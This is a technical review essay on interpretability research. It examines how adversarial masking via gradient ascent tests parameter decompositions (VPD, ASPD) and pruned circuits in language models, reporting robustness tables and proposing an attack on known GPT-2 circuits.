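The result also depends on how the weights are grouped. VPD tests rank-one subcomponents separately, although several of them may belong to one larger component. If the two parts of the cancelling pair formed a single component, one mask would scale both, and the output would stay at 2 for any mask value. The pair would then be unimportant on that input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing subcomponents separately is stricter than testing whole components, and they don't know whether this causes problems in practice.

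The criterion also does not lead to a single answer. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for both the read and the write directions. Identical directions would score 1, and untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13. Transcoders trained to copy each layer's activations were more consistent, at 0.81 for one type. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

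## Adversarial masking: searching for the most damaging removal

The causal importance criterion covers every permitted mask, but stochastic masking measures only the average damage from random ones. If a decomposition wrongly marks both parts of the cancelling pair (y = 2 + a + b, with a = 3 and b = −3) as unimportant, masks drawn at random between 0 and 1 give a root-mean-square error in y of about 1.2. The worst masks keep one part whole and remove the other, which makes the error 3.

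The gap between random and worst-case error grows with the number of parts. In a network with 100 such pairs, the random errors mostly cancel and total about 12, while the worst masks give an error of 300. A small average error is therefore weak evidence about the worst case in a network with thousands of parts.

Random masks also miss the simplest removal, which takes out every unimportant part at once. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, nearly 9,800 of the subcomponents in use have a causal importance of 0 on a typical token. If each gets its own random mask, the masks average 0.5, give or take about 0.003, so every draw leaves about half of the supposedly unimportant material in the model.

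VPD adds an adversary, an optimiser that looks for the most damaging masks. To see what it contributes, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with the same settings but no adversary. The version with the adversary predicted text much better when r was small, meaning the unimportant subcomponents were nearly gone. This fits the arithmetic above, since random masks almost never remove that much. They could also find masks that made the version trained without an adversary predict worse than random. The comparison covers one run of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the benefit varies between runs.

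### What each kind of mask detects

The table shows the error in y for right and wrong choices of the important parts. In the redundant example, y is the maximum of ten parts that all equal 1.

| Example | Parts marked as important | All unimportant parts removed | Random masks | Worst masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling pair | None (wrong) | 0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Cancelling pair | Only a (wrong) | 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
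| Cancelling pair | Both (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten redundant parts | None (wrong) | 1 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Ten redundant parts | Any one (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing all the parts judged unimportant together gives a perfect score to a circuit that wrongly leaves out the cancelling pair. Random masks give a nearly perfect score to a circuit that wrongly leaves out the redundant parts. Only the most damaging masks produce a large error for every wrong circuit.

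With a penalty of 0.1 per part marked important, training under random masks favours marking none of the ten redundant parts. But if none are marked, the loss under the worst masks is 1, so marking one becomes the better choice.

### Gradient ascent on the masks

Stochastic masking draws the r in each mask, m = g + (1 − g) · r, at random, while the adversary optimises it:

1. Start with some value of r for every subcomponent, and for the remainder that the subcomponents leave out.
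2. Run the model with the resulting masks and measure the KL divergence from the target model's output.
3. Compute how the divergence changes with each r, and move each r in the direction that raises it.
4. Set any r below 0 to 0, and any r above 1 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

This is projected gradient ascent, a standard method for finding inputs that fool image classifiers. Here it changes the masks and keeps the input fixed.

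In the cancelling pair, suppose that both parts have g = 0 and that r starts at 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b. The error is 3 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.3, and the gradient of the squared error is 1.8 for a's r and −1.8 for b's. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the values to 0.78 and 0.32, which raises the error to 1.38. The second step would move them to about 1.61 and −0.51, so the clamp sets them to 1 and 0, and the error reaches 3, the largest possible.

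If both values had started at 0.5, the error and its gradient would have been zero and the search would never have moved. A search that starts with every r at 1 also gets stuck, because the masked model is then identical to the target model and the divergence is at its minimum. Gradient ascent can also stop at a mask that is more damaging than its neighbours but not the most damaging overall, so the damage it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum.

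While the adversary raises the divergence, training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictor to lower it. Training can raise g for the parts whose removal does the damage, which narrows the range of their masks, or change the subcomponents so that the unimportant ones affect the output less. Goodfire, where four of the paper's eight authors work, describes the search in its plain-language *Paper Summary* as a stress test of both the subcomponents and the predictor's choice among them.

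### A cheap attack for training and a stronger one for evaluation

Each step of gradient ascent takes a forward and a backward pass through the model. Training ran for 400,000 steps, so a fresh 20-step attack at each training step would have taken 8 million forward and 8 million backward passes.

Bushnaq and colleagues instead keep one set of r values throughout training and update it three times per training step, or 1.2 million times in all. A training batch holds 64 texts of 512 tokens, and every subcomponent has its own r at each of the 32,768 positions. These values carry over to the next batch, even though its texts are different.

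The persistence also limits how closely r can fit any one text. The adversary uses the Adam optimiser, whose updates are usually no larger than about the learning rate, here 0.01. Each value of r therefore usually moves by no more than about 0.03 per batch and takes more than 30 batches to go from 0 to 1. By then it has been applied to more than 30 different texts, so the values of r mostly reflect removals that do damage on many texts.

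Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, with this shortcut, training could trap the adversary at a poor set of masks, which would make a low adversarial loss meaningless. They keep the stochastic loss at equal weight, mainly to stop training from stalling early, and partly to stop it from focusing on the worst case at the expense of the average.

For evaluation, they start the attack from scratch on every batch, run more steps, and give each subcomponent the same r on every text in the batch. They consider the divergence under this attack the most important measure of a decomposition's quality. At the end of training it was 0.93, compared with 0.57 for the persistent attack and 0.24 for random masks. The first two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the persistent attack masks only a random selection of the weight matrices at each step.

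They also recommend lowering the learning rate as the number of steps rises, keeping their product at about 2. With 20 steps the rate is 0.1, and with 320 steps it is about 0.006. Each r can then move about the same total distance, and the extra steps let the attack tune the masks more finely.

### Why the adversary needs a restriction

An adversarial test that can choose a different mask for every input would rule out decompositions that most people would accept. In theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few on any input. Each unused circuit still adds a little noise, most of which normally averages out.

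Suppose 1,000 idle parts each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.3 (0.01 × √1000), and random masks change the logit by only about 0.2. But an adversarial mask can remove every part that subtracts and keep the 500 or so that add, which brings the total to about 5. The criterion would count many of these parts as important, although the model does not need any of them in particular.

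Sharing r across inputs prevents most of this. On a second input the signs are different, so the same mask keeps an effectively random half of the parts, and their total is typically about 0.2. If one mask is shared across 128 inputs with independent signs, it can add at most about 0.35 to the logit on average, roughly the size of the original noise.

A systematic flaw doesn't shrink in this way. If a is 3 and b is −3 on all 128 inputs, a shared mask that removes b adds 3 to the output each time.

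The protection depends on having enough inputs. In this example, the largest average shift is about 0.4 × √(n/N) times the natural noise, where n is the number of idle parts and N the number of inputs. With 10,000 parts and 128 inputs, a shared mask could still raise the noise to about 3.5 times its natural size. Each text in the evaluation has hundreds of predictions, which should reduce the effect. Even so, some of the damage the attack finds may be tuned noise. Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally use one r for the whole dataset, but that would take too much computation during training.

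### The robustness of the decomposed language model

The table gives the divergence on 128 texts after different numbers of attack steps.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the masked model assigns about 2.3 times less probability (geometric mean) to the tokens the target model predicts. Its text is worse but not complete nonsense. At 80 steps, the factor is about 46.

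The model then collapses. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps the masked model is far above that, so it must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 when they set all the decomposed weight matrices to zero.

All this damage comes from subcomponents that the predictor had marked as wholly or partly removable. Bushnaq and colleagues criticise training without an adversary because an attack can then make the model perform worse than random guessing, but a long enough attack does the same when the decomposition was trained with an adversary. Adversarial training makes the decomposition harder to break, but it still fails the strict criterion.

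The table doesn't show how much of the damage comes from systematic flaws and how much from tuned noise. Applying the masks found on one batch to new texts could help separate the two. Damage from systematic flaws should carry over, unlike most damage from tuned noise.

The true worst case may also be larger than 40.2, since gradient ascent gives only a lower bound. The kind of verifier that certifies circuits in small image classifiers could give an upper bound, but nobody can run one on a model this large. Bushnaq and colleagues call their optimiser relatively primitive and suggest concentrating the search on promising combinations, such as restoring exactly the subcomponents that matter on another text in the same batch. A stronger attack would worsen this decomposition's figures in the table, but training against it might produce a better decomposition.

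### How much robustness is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be. If it requires too little robustness, explanations of single prompts won't combine into an explanation of the whole model, but if it is too strict, the explanation has to list thousands of idle parts.

They suggest starting from the intended use and asking which ablations a researcher might really perform, and on which texts the result matters. Suppose that someone erases a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology. The model should behave as before on everything else. Because the removals were chosen using biology texts, they are very unlikely to match the pattern of noise on, say, a particular recipe. If they did, the model would go wrong on that recipe and little else. A systematic flaw could make the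 model go wrong on many texts at once, and a shared r is good at exposing such flaws.

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that explanations produced this way are mostly but not completely faithful, because they leave out idle circuits that are slightly involved in computing the output. They consider this acceptable because the explanations are much shorter and still predict nearly every case that anyone cares about. They also suggest replacing the nearly binary importance values with a graded scale, so that a researcher could choose between a short explanation that drops weak contributors and a longer one that keeps them.

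The suggestion is sensible when a person chooses what to remove for reasons unrelated to the noise. It is less reassuring for pruning by gradient descent, which itself searches for unusual combinations. Drori's circuit for a nonsense task came from such a search. A decomposition that withstands 20 steps of attack but fails by 160 could be good enough for editing by hand and still mislead a researcher who prunes it automatically. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore run an adversary on that prompt alone when they prune for a single prediction.

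Some of the damage in the table may come from attacking rank-one subcomponents separately when the model always uses them together. This is stricter than attacking whole components, but VPD groups subcomponents into components only after training. A single mask for a component of two subcomponents moves along a line, while separate masks can take any value in a square. For the cancelling pair, the damage is greatest at the two corners of the square where one part is present without the other. For a component of 20 subcomponents, the separate masks can take any value in a 20-dimensional cube. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training, so that the adversary scales each group as a unit.

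### A challenge from larger models

The robustness table is for a small four-layer model. *Weights Read and Write Features* tested VPD on three larger models and found that it performed poorly, especially on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters.

The paper proposes an alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD also splits a weight matrix into rank-one components, but a feature of the model's activations switches each one on or off. It trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, not the whole model's. It has no ablation loss, so training never measures the effect of restoring inactive components. The paper also tests a transcoder, which it treats as another kind of parameter decomposition.

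They decomposed one matrix in each model and made two main comparisons. In the intruder test, a language model is given four texts on which a component is active and one that belongs to a different component, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.2. In the editing test, they removed the components that most affect a chosen feature and measured how far the change stayed confined to that feature. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into rarely active features. A score of 1 on the editing test is no better than removing random components.

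| Model | Intruder: ASPD | Intruder: transcoder | Intruder: VPD | Editing: ASPD | Editing: transcoder | Editing: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components could be told apart only at or barely above chance level. They also overlapped heavily. In Gemma, the sets of tokens on which two components were active had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

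Three changes were tested to make the comparison fairer to VPD. Ignoring tokens with an importance of 0.1 or less raised its intruder score to 0.53 on GPT-2 small, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Automatically adjusting the sparsity penalty didn't help. Adding ASPD's local loss, which compares the outputs of the matrix itself, raised the scores slightly. With both the local loss and the filter, VPD reached 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, above chance but well below ASPD.

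Further experiments tested whether the ablation losses were worth including by removing them from VPD with the local loss and adding an ablation loss to the transcoder.

| Method | Model | Intruder, no ablation loss | Intruder, ablation loss | Editing, no ablation loss | Editing, ablation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD with local loss | GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| VPD with local loss | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
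| VPD with local loss | Qwen-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Transcoder | GPT-2 small | 0.54 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Transcoder | Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Transcoder | Qwen-3-8B | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

For VPD, the ablation losses made editing more precise on all three models, though never much more precise than random. They made components easier to interpret on GPT-2 small and slightly harder on the other two. For the transcoder, the ablation loss lowered every score, often to chance.

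The transcoder results provide little evidence about adversarial masking. The researchers couldn't add an adversary without substantially changing the transcoder's design, so they used random masks that either keep or remove each inactive component entirely. They also never combined the ablation loss with the requirement that the components add up to the original matrix, whereas VPD uses both. In the VPD runs, they removed the random and adversarial losses together, so the effect of the adversary alone remains unknown.

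The single-matrix design also puts VPD at a disadvantage. VPD learns which subcomponents matter from changes in the model's final output. In a deep model, one matrix may have little effect on that output, and later layers can partly compensate for damage to it, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Even the worst masks then produce a weak learning signal. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices together, so the others weren't always intact when one was damaged. They also advise tuning the importance penalty for each new model, whereas the VPD runs here started from the same penalty in all three models.

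Neither explanation makes VPD practical for larger models. With these settings, applying it to one matrix of Qwen-3-8B produces components that are hard to interpret and no better for editing than random ones. The paper attributes this to the signal from the final output being too weak in deep models, which is plausible and supported by the partial gains from the local loss.

However, these tests don't measure how far the model's output changes when inactive components return in the damaging combinations an adversary would search for, and ASPD's training does nothing to prevent such changes. Its components could be easy to interpret and still describe a different computation from the model's, as some of Drori's pruned circuits did. The ASPD researchers believe the ablation loss provides an important property, because it should allow components to be edited independently in any combination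 and prevent feature splitting. They say it is unclear whether such components are attainable in practice, and leave adding the loss to ASPD for future work.

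## The same predictions pruned with and without adversarial masking

Searching for the worst masks makes pruning slower. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned their decomposed language model with and without an adversary for single predictions, such as "her" after "The princess lost". The circuits pruned with an adversary were 11 to 27 times larger. Those pruned without one gave the right answer a high probability when run alone, but almost none when an adversary restored some of the pruned parts.

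### Pruning for one prediction

The decomposition's causal importance values cover everything the model predicts, at every token of a text. Most of the 205 subcomponents that matter on a typical token have little to do with any one next word. To isolate a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the model and the subcomponents and train new causal importance values on one prompt:

1. Run the trained importance predictor on the prompt and list the subcomponents with a g above 0 at each token. These are the candidates. Every other subcomponent keeps a g of 0 throughout.
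2. Give each candidate at each token its own adjustable g, starting from the predictor's value.
3. Choose masks from the permitted range, m = g + (1 − g) · r, and run the masked model.
4. Adjust the g values to lower the loss, and repeat for 2,000 to 4,000 steps.
5. Keep every candidate whose final g is above 0.

The loss is

−log p(correct token) + λ · Σ g^0.3,

where p is the masked model's probability for one token at one position, and λ is the price of keeping a subcomponent. If p equals the model's own 0.586 for "her", the first term is 0.53, and it falls to 0 as p approaches 1.

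At 205 subcomponents per token, the three tokens of "The princess lost" would supply about 600 candidates. Tokens after "lost" can't affect the prediction.

With an adversary, half the weight of the first term goes to random masks and half to masks optimized by four steps of gradient ascent to do the most damage. When the decomposition is trained, the adversary has to reuse its choices across many texts, which stops it from exploiting noise in any one of them. This is impossible with a single prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary change only the candidates' masks and draw the masks of all other subcomponents at random. The importance predictor has already rated those others irrelevant to the whole prompt, so an adversary that combined them would mostly be exploiting noise.

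For comparison, they pruned with causal importance masking alone, which removes all the unimportant parts together. For one prompt, they also tried random masks without an adversary.

Adversarial masking might reasonably have seemed unnecessary during pruning, because the subcomponents are already fixed and pruning can only choose among them. When a decomposition is still being trained, training against a weak test can produce subcomponents that pass the test even though the model doesn't use them.

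### Circuit sizes and probabilities

The table gives the probability of the correct token under three kinds of mask. Goodfire published the penalty λ for most of the runs.

| Prediction (model's own probability) | Pruned with | Subcomponents | λ | All others removed | Random masks | Worst masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" (0.586) | Adversary | 150 | 0.09 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
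| | Random masks | 14 | – | – | – | below 0.0005 |
| | Causal importance masking | 6 | 1.0 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" (0.512) | Adversary | 160 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |
| | Causal importance masking | 6 | 1.0 | – | – | Fails |
| ">" after "< u , v" (0.547) | Adversary | 158 | 0.05 | about 1 | – | – |
| | Causal importance masking | 14 | 0.1 | Correct | – | Fails |

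The six-subcomponent circuit for "her" passes two checks but fails under adversarial masking. It gives the right word a probability of 0.895 when all other subcomponents are removed, and 0.969 when they return at random strengths. The worst masks cut the probability by a factor of more than a thousand, though they change only subcomponents that pruning had marked as removable. The first two checks alone could therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the six subcomponents are sufficient and that the others only interfere.

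Random masks alone didn't help much. They produced a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which failed the attack as badly as the circuit of six.

### The two pathways in the small circuit

To see how information moves through a circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how strongly each subcomponent drives each later one. A subcomponent's activation a is the dot product of its read direction with the incoming vector. The attribution from c′ to c is

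attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c/∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′.

The star means the gradient is blocked at every other subcomponent, so the attribution covers only the direct effect. If the source has an activation of 4 and a g of 1, and the target's activation rises by 0.5 for each unit of the source's, the attribution is 2. Because it relies on a gradient, it can understate an effect where the response is flat, for example when a head already puts almost all its attention on one token.

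The six subcomponents form two pathways. The first starts at "princess", where two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to the word. A subcomponent in the last attention layer reads their signal there, and another writes it at "lost". This pathway appears to carry the information that the subject is female. The second pathway is entirely at "lost", where two subcomponents in the third MLP layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

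The same two pathways have the largest attributions in the 150-part circuit, so they aren't artifacts of the small circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested the first pathway directly. When they removed its last subcomponent from the otherwise intact model, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his".

### What the large circuit adds

None of the six subcomponents comes from a query or key matrix, so with everything else removed, every attention score in the last layer is zero and each head attends equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". The circuit still works because its masks keep the value subcomponent at "princess" and remove it at the other two tokens. The masks thus select the right word, which attention does in the real model. Drori found the same discrepancy in a pruned pronoun circuit in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, although there the value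 nodes themselves had to distinguish names from other words.

The 150-part circuit does contain parts that direct attention. Its largest attribution into the first pathway's final step includes a key subcomponent at "princess" that is important on almost every token. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the model moves the information through a general mechanism that attends to the previous token, rather than one that looks for a female noun. The small circuit alone could not have shown this.

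The large circuit also includes more of the second pathway. In it, several subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to verbs and feed into the later subcomponents, which the small circuit connects directly to the word "lost".

Most of the other subcomponents remain unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the six can make "her" likely but can't suppress other pathways that favour different words. Nothing competes with "her" if the masks remove those pathways, but if an adversary restores them without the parts that normally suppress them, the other words become more likely than "her".

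### A prince and a lady

On "The prince lost", the model's top prediction is "his", and the two criteria again gave circuits of very different sizes. The large circuits for the two sentences share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, or 63% of the princess circuit, which is plausible for sentences that differ in one noun. The shared subcomponents include the pathway that responds to "lost". The subcomponents that carry femaleness are missing from the prince circuit.

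The two six-part circuits share no subcomponents. Both have a pathway from the noun and a pathway from the verb, but the prince circuit uses early MLP subcomponents for the verb, and the princess circuit uses later ones. In the large circuits, the early and later subcomponents belong to the same chain. Someone who compared only the small circuits would wrongly conclude that the model processes "lost" with different parts depending on whether the subject is the prince or the princess.

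The noun pathway in the small prince circuit is less specific to gender. Its subcomponents respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran this circuit on the princess sentence, it still predicted "his". They suggest that the model treats male pronouns as the default unless something contradicts them.

This experiment is weak support for that idea, because pruning rewarded the circuit for predicting "his" on a single sentence, and a circuit that always predicts "his" would do well. The removal experiment on the princess sentence is better evidence because it used the intact model, which switched to "his" when it lost the signal for femaleness.

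They also tried the small princess circuit on "The lady lost", keeping the same six subcomponents at the same positions. With everything else removed, "her" had a probability of 0.895. Under random masks its probability was only 0.275, compared with 0.969 on the original sentence, so the circuit transfers only partly. One of the six subcomponents responds to female names and words associated with women, so "lady" unsurprisingly activates the pathway. However, the 0.895 surprisingly matches the figure for "princess" to three decimals, and one of the two may be an error.

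### Closing an angle bracket

The third case is the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to remember an open bracket and close it after "v". The small circuit has 14 subcomponents and the large one has 158, most of which appear to specialise in closing brackets and other delimiters.

Two MLP subcomponents have the largest attributions to ">" in both circuits. Removing one from the intact model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then shifts its predictions towards other delimiters, such as a round bracket. The small circuit therefore includes two parts that matter a good deal for choosing the right kind of bracket.

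The small circuit misses much of how the information reaches the later MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trace it from the open bracket through the first MLP layer (layer 0) and the attention in layer 2 to the later MLP layers. They name 11 of its 14 subcomponents, and none of those 11 is in layer 1. In the large circuit, layers 1 and 2 work partly in series. Attention in layer 1 brings information about the open bracket to "v", which helps trigger a layer 2 query for an opening delimiter. Layer 2 then fetches more detail about which kind of delimiter it was.

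They tested the role of layer 1 by removing its attention output subcomponents at "v":

| What they ran | ">" before removal | ">" after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.547 | 0.015 |
| 158-part circuit, worst masks | – | 0.021 |
| 158-part circuit, all others removed | about 1 | about 1 |

The intact model needs these subcomponents, and so does the large circuit when an adversary controls the remaining parts. But when the remaining parts are absent, removing layer 1's contribution from the circuit makes no visible difference, so a search that uses this test is likely to discard it.

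This is the most convincing comparison in the paper because the circuit and the removed parts are the same in the last two rows, and only the masks differ. Differences in pruning settings therefore cannot explain the result.

Layer 1's contribution is less clear. After the removal, the intact model's top prediction was the marker that ends a document, at a probability of only 0.056, so the removal seems to have disrupted more than the bracket prediction. One of the removed subcomponents is active on code and markup in general. Removing the layer 2 attention outputs did more specific damage, because the model still retained the information that something had to be closed. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075.

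Layer 3 attention mattered much less. Its output has three subcomponents at "v" in the large circuit, one of which acts as a constant that sets the typical size of activations. Removing the other two lowered ">" only from 0.547 to 0.498. The large circuit therefore contains at least a few parts that have little effect on the intact model.

### The price of a subcomponent

The size penalty λ differed between the two criteria. For the princess sentence, λ was 0.09 with the adversary and 1.0 without it, so the penalty per subcomponent was 11 times as large for the smaller circuit. The ratio was 20 for the prince sentence and 2 for the bracket. A larger penalty gives a smaller circuit under any criterion, so the difference in λ might explain some of the gap in size.

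A rough calculation suggests that little of it does. Under causal importance masking, the six-part circuit already gives "her" a probability of 0.895, which is a loss of 0.11, so additional subcomponents could lower the loss by at most 0.11. If the penalty averages over the prompt's six tokens, as it does in the training of the decomposition, then at λ = 0.09 each fully kept subcomponent adds 0.015 to the penalty. At most seven extra subcomponents could lower the loss by more than they add to the penalty, for a total of 13. Partly kept subcomponents add less, and gradient descent may not find the circuit with the lowest combined loss and penalty, but these two effects probably don't explain an increase from 13 to 150.

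The bracket prompt allows a more direct comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues also pruned for ">" straight after "u", which the model predicts with a probability of 0.119. With an adversary and a λ of 0.1, they found a circuit of 162 subcomponents. The 14-part circuit for ">" after "v" was pruned with the same λ but no adversary. The two predictions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in circuit size is almost as large as before.

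A larger λ would probably have made the adversarial circuits much smaller. At λ = 1.0, the 150 subcomponents would incur a penalty of 25, and pruning would very likely have produced a circuit that doesn't resist the attack. The figure of 150 therefore depends on how the researcher weighs robustness against size, and a proper comparison would show the whole curve of size against robustness for each criterion.

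### A loss that rewards overconfidence

The larger problem is that the first term of the loss rewards any increase in the probability of the correct token, even beyond the model's own probability. All the adversarially pruned circuits in the table reach a probability of about 1 when the other parts are absent, although the model gives these tokens between 0.5 and 0.6.

When the 150-part circuit runs by itself, its output is far from the model's. The probability of "her" is enough to show that the KL divergence is at least 2.5, compared with at least 0.32 for the six-part circuit. The permitted masks include one that removes everything outside the circuit, so the 150-part circuit doesn't meet the causal importance criterion.

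They cite the small circuits' overconfidence as further evidence that these circuits are unfaithful, since the small circuits often do much better on the task than the model. But the large circuits are at least as overconfident, so overconfidence can't be a reason to prefer the large ones. Pruned circuits in other work have also outperformed their models when the loss rewarded the right answer.

The loss also affects which subcomponents survive. Keeping a subcomponent that pushes the model away from "her" increases both the loss and the penalty, so pruning favors removing it. The 150 subcomponents are better described as the ones that keep "her" likely whatever happens to the others. They exclude the subcomponents that prevent the model's probability for "her" from exceeding 59%.

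Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss that would avoid this, the KL divergence from the model's whole output distribution at the chosen position. Rerunning the three cases with that loss would take little compute, since each run involves one short prompt and frozen weights.

### A short attack on a single prompt

Four steps of gradient ascent is a weak attack. Pruning and evaluation both used attacks of this length, so the large circuit's 0.443 for "her" was measured under the same kind of attack used to prune it. The decomposition as a whole withstands about 20 steps reasonably well but breaks down completely by 320, and the pruned circuits may do the same. Under a longer attack, 150 subcomponents could turn out to be too few.

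The count of 150 may also be too high. The adversary works on one prompt, so it can still exploit noise among the candidates by removing only the idle ones that happen to favour "her". Pruning would then have to keep many of these, even though the model doesn't depend on any particular one.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that all 150 subcomponents likely play some role, because the optimisation would otherwise have pruned them. That follows only if "some role" includes preserving the circuit's output under adversarial masking that would never occur in ordinary use. They describe restricting the adversary to the candidates as an attempt to sidestep this problem. Pruning for a set of similar sentences with one shared set of r values could show how well the restriction works.

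The evidence is also limited to a handful of predictions in one four-layer model, two of them from nearly identical sentences. Repeating the comparison on a larger model with the same kind of components is difficult for now, because these components were barely interpretable when *Weights Read and Write Features* trained them on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

The small circuits are still incomplete. Whatever the right circuit size is for "her", six subcomponents that leave out all the attention routing don't fully explain how the model predicts it. The test on layer 1 also shows that causal importance masking can miss parts that the intact model needs.

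### The doubt about earlier circuits

Based on these cases, Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem is likely wherever researchers look for important subsets of a large network by masking without an adversary, which they think includes a large fraction of the literature on finding circuits. They also think circuits found by earlier learned-mask methods, including the one by De Cao and colleagues, are very unlikely to survive an adversary that restores the removed parts partly or in selected combinations.

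This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it by attacking any of those circuits. A search that only tests removing everything outside the circuit at once will accept combinations that work by accident, and Drori's circuits show that such accidents also happen outside parameter decomposition.

But the six-part circuits come from an unusually permissive setting. They had to predict only one token of one sentence, whereas Edge Pruning and similar methods have to match a model on many prompts with one mask, so their circuits are much less likely to succeed by accident. Edge Pruning also compares the whole output distribution, so it doesn't reward overconfidence. It replaces the activation of each removed edge with one from a similar prompt, and restoring the original activation disturbs the model less than restoring a subcomponent that had been set to zero.

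 These circuits are therefore unlikely to collapse as completely as the six-part ones did, but only an attack on them can settle the matter.

The attack would not need parameter decomposition, and it could start with the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small:

1. Take the 26-head circuit for indirect object identification and an Edge Pruning circuit for the same task, each with the replacement values from its original study.
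2. Give every omitted head or edge a mask between 0 (the replacement value) and 1 (the original activation), and hold the circuit's own parts at 1.
3. Use gradient ascent to find the masks that most increase the KL divergence from the model, with one set of masks for all prompts.
4. Apply those masks to new prompts and measure the divergence there.
5. Prune again with the adversary included in the search, at several penalties, and compare the sizes of circuits that are equally robust.

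For the 26-head circuit, the adversary would control only 118 masks. With so few, it could hardly overfit to noise in a few thousand prompts, so a large divergence on new prompts would mean that the circuit omits heads that matter systematically. If the divergence stayed close to its value without an attack, the doubt would be unfounded for that circuit. The fifth step would show how much larger a circuit has to be to pass, which the princess and bracket cases can't show for other methods.

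Compute is not an obstacle. A 320-step attack takes 320 forward and backward passes on each batch of prompts, whereas ACDC needed at least 3,401 forward passes to find a single circuit in the same model.
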